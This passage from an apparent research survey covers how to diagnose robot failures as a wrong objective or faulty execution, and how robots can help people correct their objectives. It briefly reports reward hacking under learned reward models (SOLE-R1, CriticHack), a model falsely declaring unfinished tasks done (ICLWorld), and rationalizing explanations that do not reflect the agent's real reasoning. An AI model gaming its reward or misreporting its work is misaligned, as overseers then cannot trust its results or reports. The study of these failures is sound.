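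This is a problem for any schedule fixed in advance, including Khanna and colleagues' decaying one. A resident who was happy with "Place it for me" on Monday may want the reason on Thursday, perhaps because a different carer is on duty or because the last repair didn't work. Letting people ask for more detail would handle such changes, but only if they realise they need it, and the participants who put the pen box on the upper shelf probably wouldn't have asked.

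## Was the objective wrong, or only the execution?

The owner whose laptop got wet needs to know whether the objective was wrong before she gives the robot new demonstrations. One failed run rarely shows this, because a robot that fails to detect the laptop can take the same path as one whose objective gives laptops zero weight. Different objectives can also produce the same good behaviour until the scene contains something they value differently. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), a designer, Alice, wants her robot to reach a pot of gold and to prefer dirt paths. She never thinks of lava, so her reward function gives it an arbitrary value. Wherever there is no lava, the robot behaves as it would under the reward she intended.

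Watching more runs only partly helps distinguish a wrong objective from faulty execution, because either can cause a failure that repeats. An arm that sits a few degrees away from where its software places it will pass too close to the laptop every time, even if its objective is right. The failure from a wrong objective can also disappear for weeks, because it happens only when a laptop is on the route.

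### Three checks

Three comparisons separate these causes better than repeated viewing does:

- The *tracking check* compares the path the robot's software commanded with the path the arm achieved.
- The *scoring check* compares the robot's path with the path the person would have preferred, using the robot's own objective to score both.
- The *moving check* compares the robot's route before and after someone moves the object under suspicion.

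For the tracking check, suppose the software commanded a path 30 cm from the laptop and the cup passed 8 cm from it. This is an execution failure, because the planned route was safe but the robot failed to follow it. An onlooker can't make this comparison because only the robot's records contain the commanded path.

The achieved path needs more care because a miscalibrated arm also misreports its own position. Its log would show the cup 30 cm away, and the two paths would seem to match. *Embodied Turing Machines* (2026), which diagnosed failed robot programs by reading their traces, warns that a trace shows what the program measured, which may differ from what happened. The researchers therefore checked their examples against video. At home, a fixed camera or a tape measure would provide the same check.

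### Scoring both paths

The scoring check is an old debugging method from machine learning. *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2022) calls it the Optimization Verification test and introduces it with a speech recognition program that transcribes "I love machine learning" as "I love robots." The program scores possible sentences and searches for the one with the highest score, so the error could come from the scoring or the search. To find out which, the engineer computes the score of both sentences. If the correct sentence scores higher, the search failed to find it. If it scores the same or lower, the scoring is at fault.

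Ng applies the same test to a helicopter that learns to land with its engine off, comparing its landing with a human pilot's. The pilot's landing only has to be better than the helicopter's, not the best possible.

For the coffee robot, suppose the objective has two features, the length of the path and its closeness to the laptop:

$$R = \theta_1 \times \text{length} + \theta_2 \times \text{closeness}$$

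The numbers here are invented. The robot's path has length 1.0 and closeness 0.8. The owner would have preferred a longer path that keeps clear of the laptop, with length 1.3 and closeness 0.1.

| Learned weights ($\theta_1$, $\theta_2$) | Score of the robot's path | Score of the preferred path | What is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 0 | −1.0 | −1.3 | The objective |
| −1 and −3 | −1.0 − 2.4 = −3.4 | −1.3 − 0.3 = −1.6 | The planner or the execution |

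With weights of −1 and 0, the robot's path scores higher, so the robot would choose it over the owner's even with a perfect arm and a perfect planner, the program that searches for a path. With weights of −1 and −3, the owner's path scores higher, so either the planner failed to find a better path or the arm failed to follow the one it was given. The tracking check can show which happened.

An objective can include the laptop and still be wrong because it gives closeness too little weight. The owner's path is 0.3 longer than the robot's and 0.7 lower on closeness, so it scores higher only if the weight on closeness is below about −0.43. At −0.4, the robot's path still scores higher, at −1.32 against −1.34. The explanation "The robot takes distance from the laptop into account" would then be true, but it would lead the owner to look for the fault elsewhere.

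The scoring check can also give a misleading result if the robot misses the laptop, because the laptop's term drops out and the scores are −1.0 and −1.3 whatever its weight. A wrong objective gives the same scores, so whoever runs the check has to measure closeness in the real scene to tell the two cases apart. Ng's method of error analysis by parts confirms the diagnosis. An engineer replaces one component's output with a perfect one by hand and reruns the rest. In this case, the engineer enters the laptop's true position and lets the robot plan again. If it now takes the wide route, the fault was in perception.

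The arm must also be able to follow the preferred path, or the check will wrongly attribute the failure to the planner. A single pair of paths is weak evidence that an objective is right, since the objective may rank other pairs badly. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) extends the idea to many paths, scoring how well a reward function's ranking of them agrees with a person's. In its user study, 64% of participants least liked having only the reward function to go on. One complained of having to look at it "and guess what will happen". The method is meant for professional reward designers, so an owner with no training would probably find a bare list of weights even less useful.

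### Learned scores that reward the wrong thing

Many robots now train on scores that a vision-language model gives to video of each attempt, and researchers have begun to test those scores in a similar way. *SOLE-R1* (2026) compares the success a model perceives with the robot's true success. High perceived success with low true success means reward hacking, where the robot raises its score without doing the task. If both are low, the model has correctly scored the attempt as a failure, but its scores were too flat or noisy for the robot to improve. Only reward hacking is a wrong objective in the sense that matters to the coffee robot's owner. General models such as GPT-5 and Gemini mainly failed through reward hacking, while the specialised SOLE-R1 model more often gave too weak a signal.

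A wrong objective can also improve a robot's success rate, so a rising success rate doesn't show that the objective is right. *CriticHack* (2026) trained a simulated robot to open a drawer with a distractor nearby. Training on the true reward increased only its successes. Training on Robometer, a learned reward model, increased both its successes and the failures in which it opened the distractor. Those failures ended up 9.2 percentage points more common than under the true reward ($p = 0.008$). Across five training runs, 302 attempts that had previously failed in some other way became successes, and 189 became failures in which the robot opened the distractor.

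*Robometer* (2026), the paper that introduced the reward model, includes examples of the model detecting what the paper calls semantic failures, where the robot moves smoothly but violates the instruction. The model's progress estimate stays low in those clips. The results in *CriticHack* suggest that detecting such failures in chosen examples is not enough, because training searches for any behaviour that scores highly.

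### Moving the laptop

An owner can't read the weights in her robot's objective, and a robot that runs on a vision-language-action model may have no explicit objective. She can still do the moving check, which needs only the laptop and an empty cup. She sends the robot past the laptop, moves the laptop to the other side of the desk, and sends the robot again without changing anything else.

| Cause of the spill | Tracking check | Scoring check, with closeness measured in the real scene | Moving check |
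|---|---|---|---|
| The objective gives no weight to laptops | Paths match | Robot's path wins | Same route |
| The camera missed the laptop | Paths match | Preferred path wins | Same route, unless the laptop is now easier to detect |
| The planner found a poor path | Paths match | Preferred path wins | Route may change but can still pass too close |
| The arm is miscalibrated | Paths differ | Preferred path wins | Route changes, with the same error in position |

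The moving check alone can't distinguish a zero weight from a laptop the robot failed to detect. If the commanded route shifts whenever the laptop does, the check rules out both, and a miscalibrated arm becomes more likely. The route can also stay the same because the laptop was never close enough to matter, so the choice of positions is important. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) offers a way to choose them. The tester starts from her own reward function and computes a minimal set of situations that pin down its preferences. She then asks the robot what it would do in each, and checks whether that action is the best one under her reward. She doesn't need access to the robot's objective, but she does need to express her own in numbers. An owner can approximate this method by putting the laptop directly on the shortest route, where a robot whose objective gave weight to avoiding laptops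 would have to go round.

A safety filter can hide a wrong objective. *Asking Smarter Questions* showed people simulated coffee-carrying paths because running arbitrary paths on a real arm is unsafe, and a filtered robot shows only acceptable behaviour. If a filter keeps the arm away from every object, the robot will go round the laptop whatever its objective.

Software can do some of this rearranging. Electronics For You's *efficient human guided training for household robots* describes a system that searches for changes to a scene's features that would have let the robot succeed, then shows them to the user. Its developers tested it on simulated navigation, unlocking and object placement. Because it helps people give better training data, it belongs with the methods that repair the objective.

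### Systems that can report a bad plan but not a bad goal

Most systems that sort robot failures have no way to report a wrong objective. For example, REFLECT's planning and execution branches both take the goal as given.

Newer classifications use evidence more carefully but make the same assumption. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) attributes each failed run to the earliest error that the robot never recovered from. Three reviewers independently sorted 30 failed runs using the video, the robot's history and the simulator's record of the objects, and their majority verdict matched the original label in 27. *Embodied Turing Machines* classifies a failure by the smallest change that would have prevented it. It has classes for perception, contact, incomplete logic and poor code design, but none for changing what the robot was trying to do.

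*RoboQuest* (2026) comes closest to examining what the robot knew. It classifies each unmet requirement by whether the robot lacked evidence, had the evidence but decided wrongly, or failed in execution. When a robot overlooks its own error, *RoboQuest* counts this as a wrong decision if the evidence had appeared in the robot's camera views, and as missing evidence if it had not. Missing evidence and wrong decisions together accounted for 66% to 78% of failures, so even leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, failed mostly for reasons other than execution. Because this method only classifies unmet requirements, it cannot identify a requirement that was missing from the objective.

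Taking the goal as given is reasonable in a benchmark, where researchers set the goal, but in a home it leads to a predictable misdiagnosis. If the goal is "cup on the desk" and the owner reports that the coffee run failed, a system like REFLECT will find that every step succeeded and search the plan for a mistake. It might suggest moving the laptop first. That would protect this laptop, but the robot could still carry the next cup past a tablet.

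Asking the robot what it is trying to do gets around part of the problem. *ICLWorld* (2026) tests models that must learn a rule from demonstrations, such as the colour order for loading four blocks into a box, and asks them to state the rule before they act. GPT-6 Astra usually stated it correctly and gave up in 76% of its failed runs, so the researchers attribute its failures to execution. Claude Opus 5.5 declared the task done in 56% of its failed runs. If a robot says it is done when the box is unfinished, its owner can't tell whether it misjudged the camera images or had a different idea of the task, unless somebody asked for the rule beforehand. Even a correct answer is weaker evidence than the moving check, since a model can state a rule that its movements don't follow.

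### When the objective looks right to the person

The scoring check relies on the person knowing which path to prefer, but her picture of the robot may be wrong. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) trace some wrong objectives to a mismatch between what a person believes about the robot and how it actually works. They start from the person's expectations, which specify the states the robot should reach or avoid. She picks a reward function that would meet all of them if her beliefs about the robot were correct. They call this reward *human-sufficient*. It is *misspecified* if at least one of the best policies under it for the actual robot breaks an expectation.

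Suppose the coffee robot's owner believes that the gripper always keeps the cup level. She asks for the shortest path and sees no reason to mention laptops, because she thinks a level cup can't spill. But the real arm tips the cup when it turns. She isn't wrong about what she values, so asking how much she cares about her laptop wouldn't help. Telling her that the arm tips the cup when it turns would correct her belief about the robot and let her correct the objective herself.

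Their first theorem is that, in some situations, no reward function can both look right to the person and work on the robot. The proof uses a robot that can press only one of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. Its supervisor wants the safe state but has the switches confused, so she rejects any reward that makes the robot press the right switch, because she thinks it will lead to the unsafe state. The robot can do the task, so nothing is wrong with its execution, but no change to the reward will satisfy her until someone tells her which switch is which.

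The example depends on rewarding the switch press rather than its result. If she could reward reaching the safe state, a robot with a correct model of its switches would press the right one. This is a good reason to state goals as outcomes where possible, and it makes the theorem less alarming than it first appears. But the problem is real, because people often write their beliefs about how to do a task into the reward.

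Mechergui and Sreedharan also built a method that infers a person's expectations from the reward she specified. The robot works out which policies would be best under that reward if her picture were correct. Any state she meant to forbid must be one that none of these policies visits, and any state she requires must be one that they all visit. This gives two lists of candidate states. The robot then looks for a plan that respects both lists given its real abilities. Where the lists conflict, it asks her about particular states, in effect "Do I need to avoid this?"

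In simulated grid worlds of up to 12 by 12 squares, the method needed an average of 1.4 to 14.25 questions, depending on the problem, and always met the expectations. A simplified version of the method from *Inverse Reward Design*, which asks no questions, broke about one to six expectations. A program with the correct answers replied to the questions, so the tests don't show whether people could answer them. The method also needs an accurate model of the person's mistaken beliefs, which a household robot would have trouble getting.

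### What people notice without help

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether non-experts can tell a wrong objective from a failed execution without help. The closest recent evidence concerns how they react to different failures. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses three categories from research on human error. In a *slip*, which is an execution failure, the plan is right but the movement fails. In a *lapse*, the robot loses a correct plan partway and stops making progress. In a *mistake*, the plan is wrong, so the robot handles the wrong object or puts it in the wrong place.

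The researchers showed 326 online participants a video of a robot arm that was supposed to put a disposable water bottle in the trash. Before and after the video, each person bet $2 either on the robot succeeding next time or on a coin flip, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Ratings for coin bets counted as negative, so scores ran from −5 to 5. The table gives the average change in score after one video.

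| What the robot did | Change after the failure | Change if it then succeeded in the same video |
|---|---|---|
| Slip: pushed the bottle instead of gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Lapse: froze for 15 seconds | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Mistake: put a marker in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Mistake: put a stapler in the trash | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Mistake: put a reusable thermos in the trash | +0.19 | +1.93 |

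The evidence that the type of failure matters is weak by the study's own standard ($p = 0.034$, or 0.068 after correction for multiple tests), and each group had only about 30 people. The thermos result is still striking. In that group, the robot threw away a thermos and left the bottle it should have discarded on the table, yet 42% judged the run a success.

A mistake in this sense may or may not come from a wrong objective. The robot might have misidentified the thermos, misread the instruction, or learned that anything shaped like a bottle belongs in the trash. The video would look the same in each case. Some people who saw the marker go into the mug attributed it to disobedience, so they did consider what the robot was trying to do. Others saw a physical problem where there was none. When Violette and colleagues asked whether the robot had difficulty moving the bottle, 29% of all participants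 gave an answer that didn't match their video, mostly because they reported difficulty after a lapse or a mistake. A homeowner who made the same error might adjust a gripper that was working properly.

Some of the information people need is hidden from them. Ramaraj and colleagues divide the information behind a failure into features that people commonly define, those they define less commonly, and hidden ones. The weights in an objective are hidden, which may be why being able to ask about the robot's reasoning helped people in their study. People may also not realise what they are missing. Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Mental Models*, followed users of a robot outside the laboratory from week to week, hypothesising that how well people feel they understand the robot can differ from how accurate their understanding is.

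Confidence also came back quickly. After two more videos of success, 95% of Violette and colleagues' participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5, whatever they had seen first. That is reasonable if the failure was a slip, but it can be a mistake if the objective was wrong, because two successful deliveries to a desk without a laptop reveal as little about the objective as Alice's tests revealed about lava.

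## What can a robot say to help people correct its objective?

The scoring and moving checks can show an owner that her robot's objective is wrong, but they don't correct it. If she demonstrates the whole task again, she may neglect the laptop for the same reason as before. The robot could help by telling her which part of its objective it is unsure about. Unlike the explanations in earlier sections, this message describes a gap in what the robot has learned about her wishes, and the gap may exist before anything goes wrong.

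Merker and colleagues built Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), a system that looks for a feature a person probably neglected in their demonstrations, names it in a sentence, and asks for a few more demonstrations.

### Weight times attention

ASQ assumes that people tend to demonstrate paths that score well by their own standards, but that they attend to some features more than others. Besides its weight $\theta_i$, each feature $i$ therefore has a degree of attention $\beta_i$, which is how reliably the demonstrations reflect that weight. The probability that the person demonstrates a path $\tau$ is

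$$P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\right)$$

where $\phi_i(\tau)$ is the total of feature $i$ along the path. The weight and the attention enter the formula only as a product, so the demonstrations can reveal the product but not its two parts.

Suppose two paths are equally long, but one has a closeness to the laptop of 0.8 and the other 0.1. With invented weights, three teachers would behave as follows.

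| Teacher | Weight on closeness | Attention | Product | Odds of demonstrating the clear path over the close one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares and attends | −3 | 1 | −3 | $e^{2.1}$, or about 8 to 1 |
| Cares but has too much else to attend to | −3 | 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| Doesn't care | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 to 1 |

The distracted teacher and the indifferent one produce the same spread of paths, so a hundred more demonstrations from each would not distinguish them, but a question from the robot would. If the question draws the distracted teacher's attention to the laptop, her attention rises to 1 and she starts to keep clear of it, while the indifferent teacher goes on as before. Merker and colleagues therefore describe the question as a causal intervention.

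### Finding the neglected feature

ASQ decides what to ask about by measuring how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. Suppose that in five demonstrations the cup passes 10, 35, 22, 48 and 15 cm from the laptop, and travels 12, 14, 13, 12 and 14 cm above the table. The variance is about 240 for the distance and 1 for the height, which suggests that the teacher controlled the height and not the distance.

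Raw variances can mislead, because some features vary little whatever the teacher does. Merker and colleagues therefore simulated teachers who attended to each possible combination of features, and recorded how much each feature varied when a teacher attended to it and when a teacher ignored it. ASQ compares the real teacher's variances with both records.

It then weighs up every possible set of neglected features. Suppose the likelihood of the observed laptop variance is 0.02 if the teacher attended to the laptop and 0.10 if not, and that the corresponding figures for height are 0.30 and 0.05. If all four sets were equally probable beforehand, the calculation would be:

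| Neglected features | Likelihood | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006 | 14% |
| Laptop distance | 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.030 | 71% |
| Height | 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 | 2% |
| Both | 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 | 12% |

ASQ would ask about the laptop. Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the features vary independently, but Merker and colleagues acknowledge that real features are often correlated. For example, a path that moves away from a person may also move toward the laptop.

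The number of sets doubles with each feature, so four features give 16 sets and eight give 256. Features that nobody cares about would also vary widely and prompt pointless questions. ASQ therefore first asks a language model, GPT-5.2 in the experiments, whether a typical person would consider each feature necessary for the task, and instructs it to answer no when this is unclear. This keeps the robot from asking about a fork, but the robot would probably also never ask about an owner's unusual preference, such as keeping coffee away from an heirloom bowl.

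### One sentence and a new way of learning

The robot uses a template to say, "I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop," and then asks for a demonstration that focuses on that distance.

In the new demonstrations, a person who concentrates on the laptop may let the cup tilt. A robot that pooled these with the earlier demonstrations would learn that tilting matters less than it does. ASQ avoids this by assuming that the person's attention differed between the two sets.

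| Demonstrations | Attention to laptop distance | Attention to the other features |
|---|---|---|
| Before the question | Low | High |
| After the question | High | Low |

It then looks for one set of weights $\theta$ that fits both, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{n_1\,\mathcal{L}_1(\theta, \beta^{\text{before}}) + n_2\,\mathcal{L}_2(\theta, \beta^{\text{after}})}{n_1 + n_2}$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of demonstrations in the two sets, and each $\mathcal{L}$ measures how improbable its set is under the weights and the assumed attention. The new demonstrations mostly determine the laptop's weight, and the old ones mostly determine the other weights. In simulation, where the teachers behaved as the model assumes, ASQ recovered the true objective with fewer extra demonstrations than asking about features at random.

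### What twelve people taught a real arm

Merker and colleagues then tested ASQ with 12 people, who taught a real arm to carry a mug by moving the arm with their hands. The robot had already learned from a fixed set of demonstrations that neglected either the distance to people or the distance to the laptop. Each participant gave three new demonstrations for each of these two gaps, under three conditions:

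- *Unguided*: they heard only a request to show the robot how to move the mug.
- *Rollout*: they first watched the robot carry the mug along the path it thought best.
- *Explanation*: they heard the sentence naming the neglected feature.

The researchers measured how much the new demonstrations changed the quality of the paths the robot chose. A change of 1 equals the full gap between the best and worst available paths. The main analysis used the special attention settings only in the explanation condition, because the other conditions gave the robot no grounds to assume what the person was attending to. The table also includes the explanation condition without those settings.

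| Condition | Attention settings used | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | No | −0.018 |
| Rollout | No | −0.016 |
| Explanation | No | −0.017 |
| Explanation | Yes | +0.021 |

The explanation with its settings did significantly better than the other two conditions ($p < 0.001$). But without the settings, the demonstrations people gave after hearing the sentence made the robot slightly worse, as did the demonstrations in the other two conditions. When the researchers applied the settings to all three conditions, the differences still favoured the explanation but were no longer significant (all $p \geq 0.183$).

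The benefit therefore came mainly from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. The sentence still helped, because it gave the robot a reason to believe that the person was attending to the laptop. The study is too small to show that the sentence also led people to give better demonstrations. Even the successful combination improved the robot's paths by only about 2% of the range.

After hearing the sentence, people overwhelmingly reported emphasising the named feature, and they controlled the other features less tightly. In the rollout condition, people often misidentified what the robot had failed to learn, even though the researchers had given everyone a list of the four goals. This is further evidence that watching a robot is a poor way to find a fault in its objective.

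The sentence was also ambiguous, because "distance to the laptop" names a feature without saying what the robot might have wrong about it. Some participants kept the mug as far from the laptop as they could. Others showed a safe working distance, which was closer than they had kept it in the other conditions. The average distance hardly changed, but the spread between participants more than doubled compared with the unguided condition. If one person mixed the two readings, ASQ could infer from the resulting spread that they don't care about the laptop, since it now assumes they are attending to it. A fuller sentence, such as "I don't know whether to keep away from the laptop, or how far," might prevent this. Merker and colleagues suggest adding pictures of the intended behaviour.

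The explanation did not make teaching noticeably easier. Workload ratings, on a scale of 0 to 100, were 25.6 with the explanation, 28.1 unguided and 28.3 after a rollout, differences that could easily be due to chance. Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred the rollout and two preferred no guidance. One who preferred the rollout found it easier to teach by making the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory". A robot could show its path and then name the feature, but the study did not include that combination.

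### How far the result reaches

The study left out several difficulties that an owner would face. The explanation always named the right feature, but a working system would sometimes choose the wrong one. Participants rated their experience with robots at 4.2 out of 7 on average, so many of them were not complete novices.

The study's main limitation is that the researchers gave participants a list of four goals, which included keeping the mug away from electronics. This meant nobody was indifferent to the laptop, so the study couldn't test whether ASQ distinguishes indifference from inattention in real people. It also didn't include anyone who had never thought about laptops, for whom the sentence might be most useful. Participants were also filling gaps in someone else's demonstrations, not their own.

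Merker and colleagues propose adding a step in which the robot asks whether the feature matters before it requests demonstrations. An owner who doesn't care about it could then say no and skip the demonstrations.

### Choosing between two paths

A person who struggled to show the right distance may struggle again, so in *Asking Smarter Questions* the same researchers replaced the extra demonstrations with choices. The robot shows two simulated paths side by side, and the person picks the better one.

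Earlier systems of this kind start from whatever the robot learned from the demonstrations, including its wrong belief about the laptop, and spend their early questions undoing it. The new system edits that belief first. It keeps what the robot learned about well-taught features, discards what it learned about neglected ones, and pushes the weights of irrelevant features toward zero. It then picks the pair of paths $Q$ whose answer $q$ should reduce its uncertainty about the weights $w$ the most:

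$$Q^* = \arg\max_{Q}\; H(w) - \mathbb{E}_q\left[H(w \mid q, Q)\right]$$

where $H$ is entropy. Since most of the remaining uncertainty concerns the laptop, the robot tends to choose pairs that differ in their distance from it. In simulation, editing the belief improved the learned objective by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with the standard method.

The robot can also add a sentence to each question saying that it is uncertain about the named feature and asking the person to focus on it. In a study, 12 people each answered ten questions per task, with and without the edited belief and with and without the sentence. Either change alone improved the learned objective over the standard method by about the same amount ($p = 0.976$), and both together did best. The sentence also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the workload rating from about 25 to about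 17. As in ASQ, adding the sentence changes how the robot interprets the answers, because it then assumes that the person considered only the named feature. The study did not separate the effect of this assumption from the sentence's effect on people.

The choices greatly reduced physical effort. Participants rated physical demand at 3.8 out of 100, against 31.7 for people who moved the arm by hand in the ASQ study. Overall workload was not significantly lower, and the comparison is between two different groups of 12.

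In the simulations with a single neglected feature, the sentence naming it helped at first, but the learned objective then got worse as more answers came in. A person told to look only at the laptop will choose the path further from it every time, which teaches the robot to avoid the laptop but not how long a detour the person would accept. In the previous section's example, the owner's preferred path won only if the weight on closeness was below about −0.43, and answers based only on distance from the laptop do little to locate that threshold. One participant noticed the problem and wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others. The researchers suggest widening the person's focus as the robot becomes more certain, but they haven't tested when to do so.

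The diagnosis can also be wrong. In some simulations, the system classified a well-taught feature as neglected and discarded correct information about it. The robot then started out worse and needed several answers to recover. In the user study, the robot again received the correct diagnosis.

*CRED* (2026) uses counterfactual reasoning to build better pairs of paths for people to compare, rather than adding a sentence of explanation. In a study, 25 people found these pairs easier to evaluate and less mentally demanding than those from the other methods tested.

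### Asking whether a difference should matter

A policy trained by imitation may have no reward weights to examine. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that needs only the policy's behaviour. In the paper's example, a robot trained in a factory on ceramic and metal mugs crashes when its new owner asks for her glass mug.

The method starts when the owner reports the failure and demonstrates the task once in the same scene. A program then edits the scene, for instance by changing a colour or a material or removing an object, and runs the policy in each edited version. It looks for the fewest edits that make the policy act as the owner did:

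$$\min_{\Delta\phi}\;\big(\text{number of edits in } \Delta\phi\big) \quad \text{such that} \quad \left|a_t^{\text{edited}} - a_t^{\text{owner}}\right| < \epsilon \;\text{ at every step } t$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$ and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. Suppose removing the coffee table makes no difference, but changing the mug from glass to ceramic leads the robot to fetch it as the owner had. The owner then sees the failed run beside the successful one, which Peng and colleagues call a *counterfactual demonstration*, and learns that the robot failed because of the mug's material. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro's cube-stacking robot similarly searched for a nearby success, but its explanation gave only the cause of the failure.

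Peng and colleagues add a question for the owner about whether the material should matter. She might say no, because a mug can be made of any material, or yes, because she thinks of the glass object as a cup and doesn't want the robot to bring it when she asks for a mug. The failure is the same in both cases, so the robot can't tell from the failure alone which objective is right.

If she says no, the program copies her demonstration many times, changing the material in the images but not the actions, and trains the policy further on the copies. One tabletop simulator in the tests had 81 colours, so a single demonstration could teach the policy to ignore colour. If she says yes, the program uses only her original demonstration.

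### What users could diagnose

In a pilot study, Peng and colleagues asked five people which properties of the scene were relevant to the robot's task, without showing them any counterfactuals. None did better than chance. Two chose too many properties because they were unsure how each affected the robot. The other three chose too few because they didn't imagine how the scene could vary. When the task was to put an object on the blue pan, they selected the target's colour but not its shape, because it hadn't occurred to them that the target might not be a pan.

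The main study had 20 participants, few of whom had worked with machine learning, and 12 simulated tasks. In all three simulated environments, people identified the cause of the failure significantly more often with a counterfactual demonstration than without one ($p < 0.001$). The gain was largest in the environment with the most shapes and colours. The paper describes the comparison as between separate groups, but it also describes participants answering before seeing the counterfactual and again afterwards. If each participant did answer twice, part of the gain may come from the second attempt.

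When the researchers assigned a goal for which the difference should matter, such as going to the blue object, participants recognised this 79% of the time. In the remaining cases, they would have given the robot a wrong objective by teaching it to ignore something their goal depended on.

The study tested only this part of the process. A program supplied the demonstrations, so nobody had to perform the task. The researchers retrained the robot on simulated feedback that was correct as often as the participants had been, rather than on individual participants' answers, and found that more accurate feedback made retraining more efficient.

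The method also depends on the policy behaving well in some similar scene. Suppose the coffee robot learned to go round vases but not laptops, and its owner demonstrates a detour round a laptop. Replacing the laptop with a vase would make the robot take the same detour, and the program could ask whether the type of object should matter. If the robot never goes round anything, no edit to the scene will produce the detour, so the program has no question to ask. ASQ can handle that case if laptop distance is on its list of features.

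### What the person has to do

The methods ask for quite different things from the person and from the designer.

| | ASQ | *Asking Smarter Questions* | *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the robot asks | Demonstrate the task | Demonstrate the task | Report the failure and demonstrate the task once |
| What the robot presents | The name of a neglected feature | The same name, with two paths | A change to the scene, with the failed and successful runs |
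| The person's answer | More demonstrations (three per feature in the study) | A series of choices (ten per task in the study) | Whether the change should matter |
| What the designer supplies | A list of features | A list of features | A list of properties and a program that can edit them in images |

A yes-or-no answer takes the least effort, but it also makes a misunderstanding hardest to detect. If someone misreads ASQ's sentence, their demonstrations may look inconsistent, and the robot could check with them. A mistaken "no, the material doesn't matter" looks like any other answer, and the program would immediately copy the mistake into many training examples. Repeating the answer back with its consequence ("So I should bring any mug, including glass ones?") would be a simple safeguard.

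All three methods also depend on a list of features that someone prepared. If "distance to the laptop" is missing from it, the robot will never ask about laptops. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024) has a language model propose missing features by comparing contrasting paths. This works only when the model's assumptions match what the person wants, and the tests used the true objective, not a person, to judge success.

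### When the person supplies the words

Sometimes it is easier for the person to tell the robot what it has wrong. In *Masked IRL* (2025), people pair their demonstrations with an instruction, and a language model infers which parts of the scene are relevant. Training then penalises the objective for responding to the other parts. If the instruction is vague, the model uses the demonstrations to interpret it. This leaves the person with less to do, but if the language model guesses wrong and nobody checks, the error ends up in the objective.

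*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents a system that lets people correct a robot's objective step by step. Study participants watched the robot's current path beside a better one and typed a correction, and the robot updated its objective before showing the next path. By the end of the sequence, the system had learned the intended objective. The methods it was compared with got worse over time because they accumulated irrelevant features. However, participants always saw the path they were aiming for, which made the error much easier to spot than it would be at home.

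A person can also correct a robot by rearranging the scene instead of using words. When a person pushes an arm away from a laptop that has a cup beside it, the arm moves away from both, so the robot can't tell which one mattered. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), the person moves the laptop while the robot's path stays fixed. Because only the laptop moves, the robot can tell that it is the reason for the correction.

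Ngui and colleagues tested the system with a laptop and a cup side by side. When they corrected the arm, no version of the system learned that the laptop was the problem. The best version learned an objective close to the true one from corrections to the scene, while others learned to avoid too wide an area. Ngui and colleagues made all the corrections themselves and plan to study how people choose between moving the robot and changing the scene.

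They also plan to use edits at the limit of what a person finds acceptable. An owner could slide the laptop toward the path until she begins to worry, and the robot could use that distance to estimate how large a detour the laptop is worth. That would provide the information missing from the choices in *Asking Smarter Questions*, where people looked only at the named feature.

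## Why can a convincing explanation be false?

Suppose the owner of the coffee-stained laptop asks her robot what went wrong, and it gives three reasonable-sounding sentences, each false in a different way.

| What the sentence is about | What the robot says | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | "The cup tipped as I put it down." | The cup tipped earlier, while the arm was turning above the laptop |
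| What caused it | "The grip was too weak." | The grip was normal, but the cup was wet |
| How the robot decided | "I passed close to the laptop because going round would have taken too long." | The objective gave laptops no weight, so the robot never compared the risk with the length of a detour |

A video would reveal the error about what happened, but finding the error about the cause requires a comparison with a dry cup. Neither would reveal anything about the computation described in the last sentence.

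### What an outside observer can get right

A vision-language model that receives only the video could still do well on the first two subjects. It might correctly report that the cup passed 8 cm from the laptop and tipped when the arm turned, and that a lid would have kept the coffee in.

A robot that failed to detect a laptop and one whose objective ignores laptops can produce identical videos. A model that has only the video will therefore give both robots the same explanation, apart from random variation in wording. If the explanation includes "the robot did not notice the laptop", that claim is true of one robot and false of the other. A better model would not solve this, because the video lacks the information it needs.

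A robot's explanation of its own failure may be no more reliable than an outside observer's. In many systems, a separate program writes the explanation from the robot's position, its surroundings and its last action, so that program is also an outside observer, even if it runs on the robot's own computer.

### Explanations designed to sound human

Some researchers have accepted this limitation on purpose. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, built a program that explained the moves of a software agent playing the arcade game Frogger. They defined *rationalization* as explaining behaviour as if a human had performed it, and said that such an explanation need not reflect how the agent chose its moves. They pointed out that people also lack full access to their own reasons and make up plausible ones when pressed.

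Twelve people played a game while thinking aloud, producing 225 moves paired with remarks. The researchers turned these into a grammar that generated many similar sentences, then trained a neural network to translate the state of the game and an agent's move into such a sentence. The network's output counted as correct if the grammar would have produced that type of sentence in the same situation. On three game maps, the network was correct 69% to 80% of the time, compared with 17% to 20% for always using the most common type. A network could score 100% on this test without any information about the agent's reasons.

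Fifty-three people then watched three robots that behaved identically, whether they succeeded or failed. One gave rationalizations, one announced its moves and one displayed numbers. More participants ranked the rationalizing robot first for satisfaction than either of the others, and one said that its remarks let them "get into" its mind. But those remarks were closer to the thinking of the twelve players than to the robot's own decision process.

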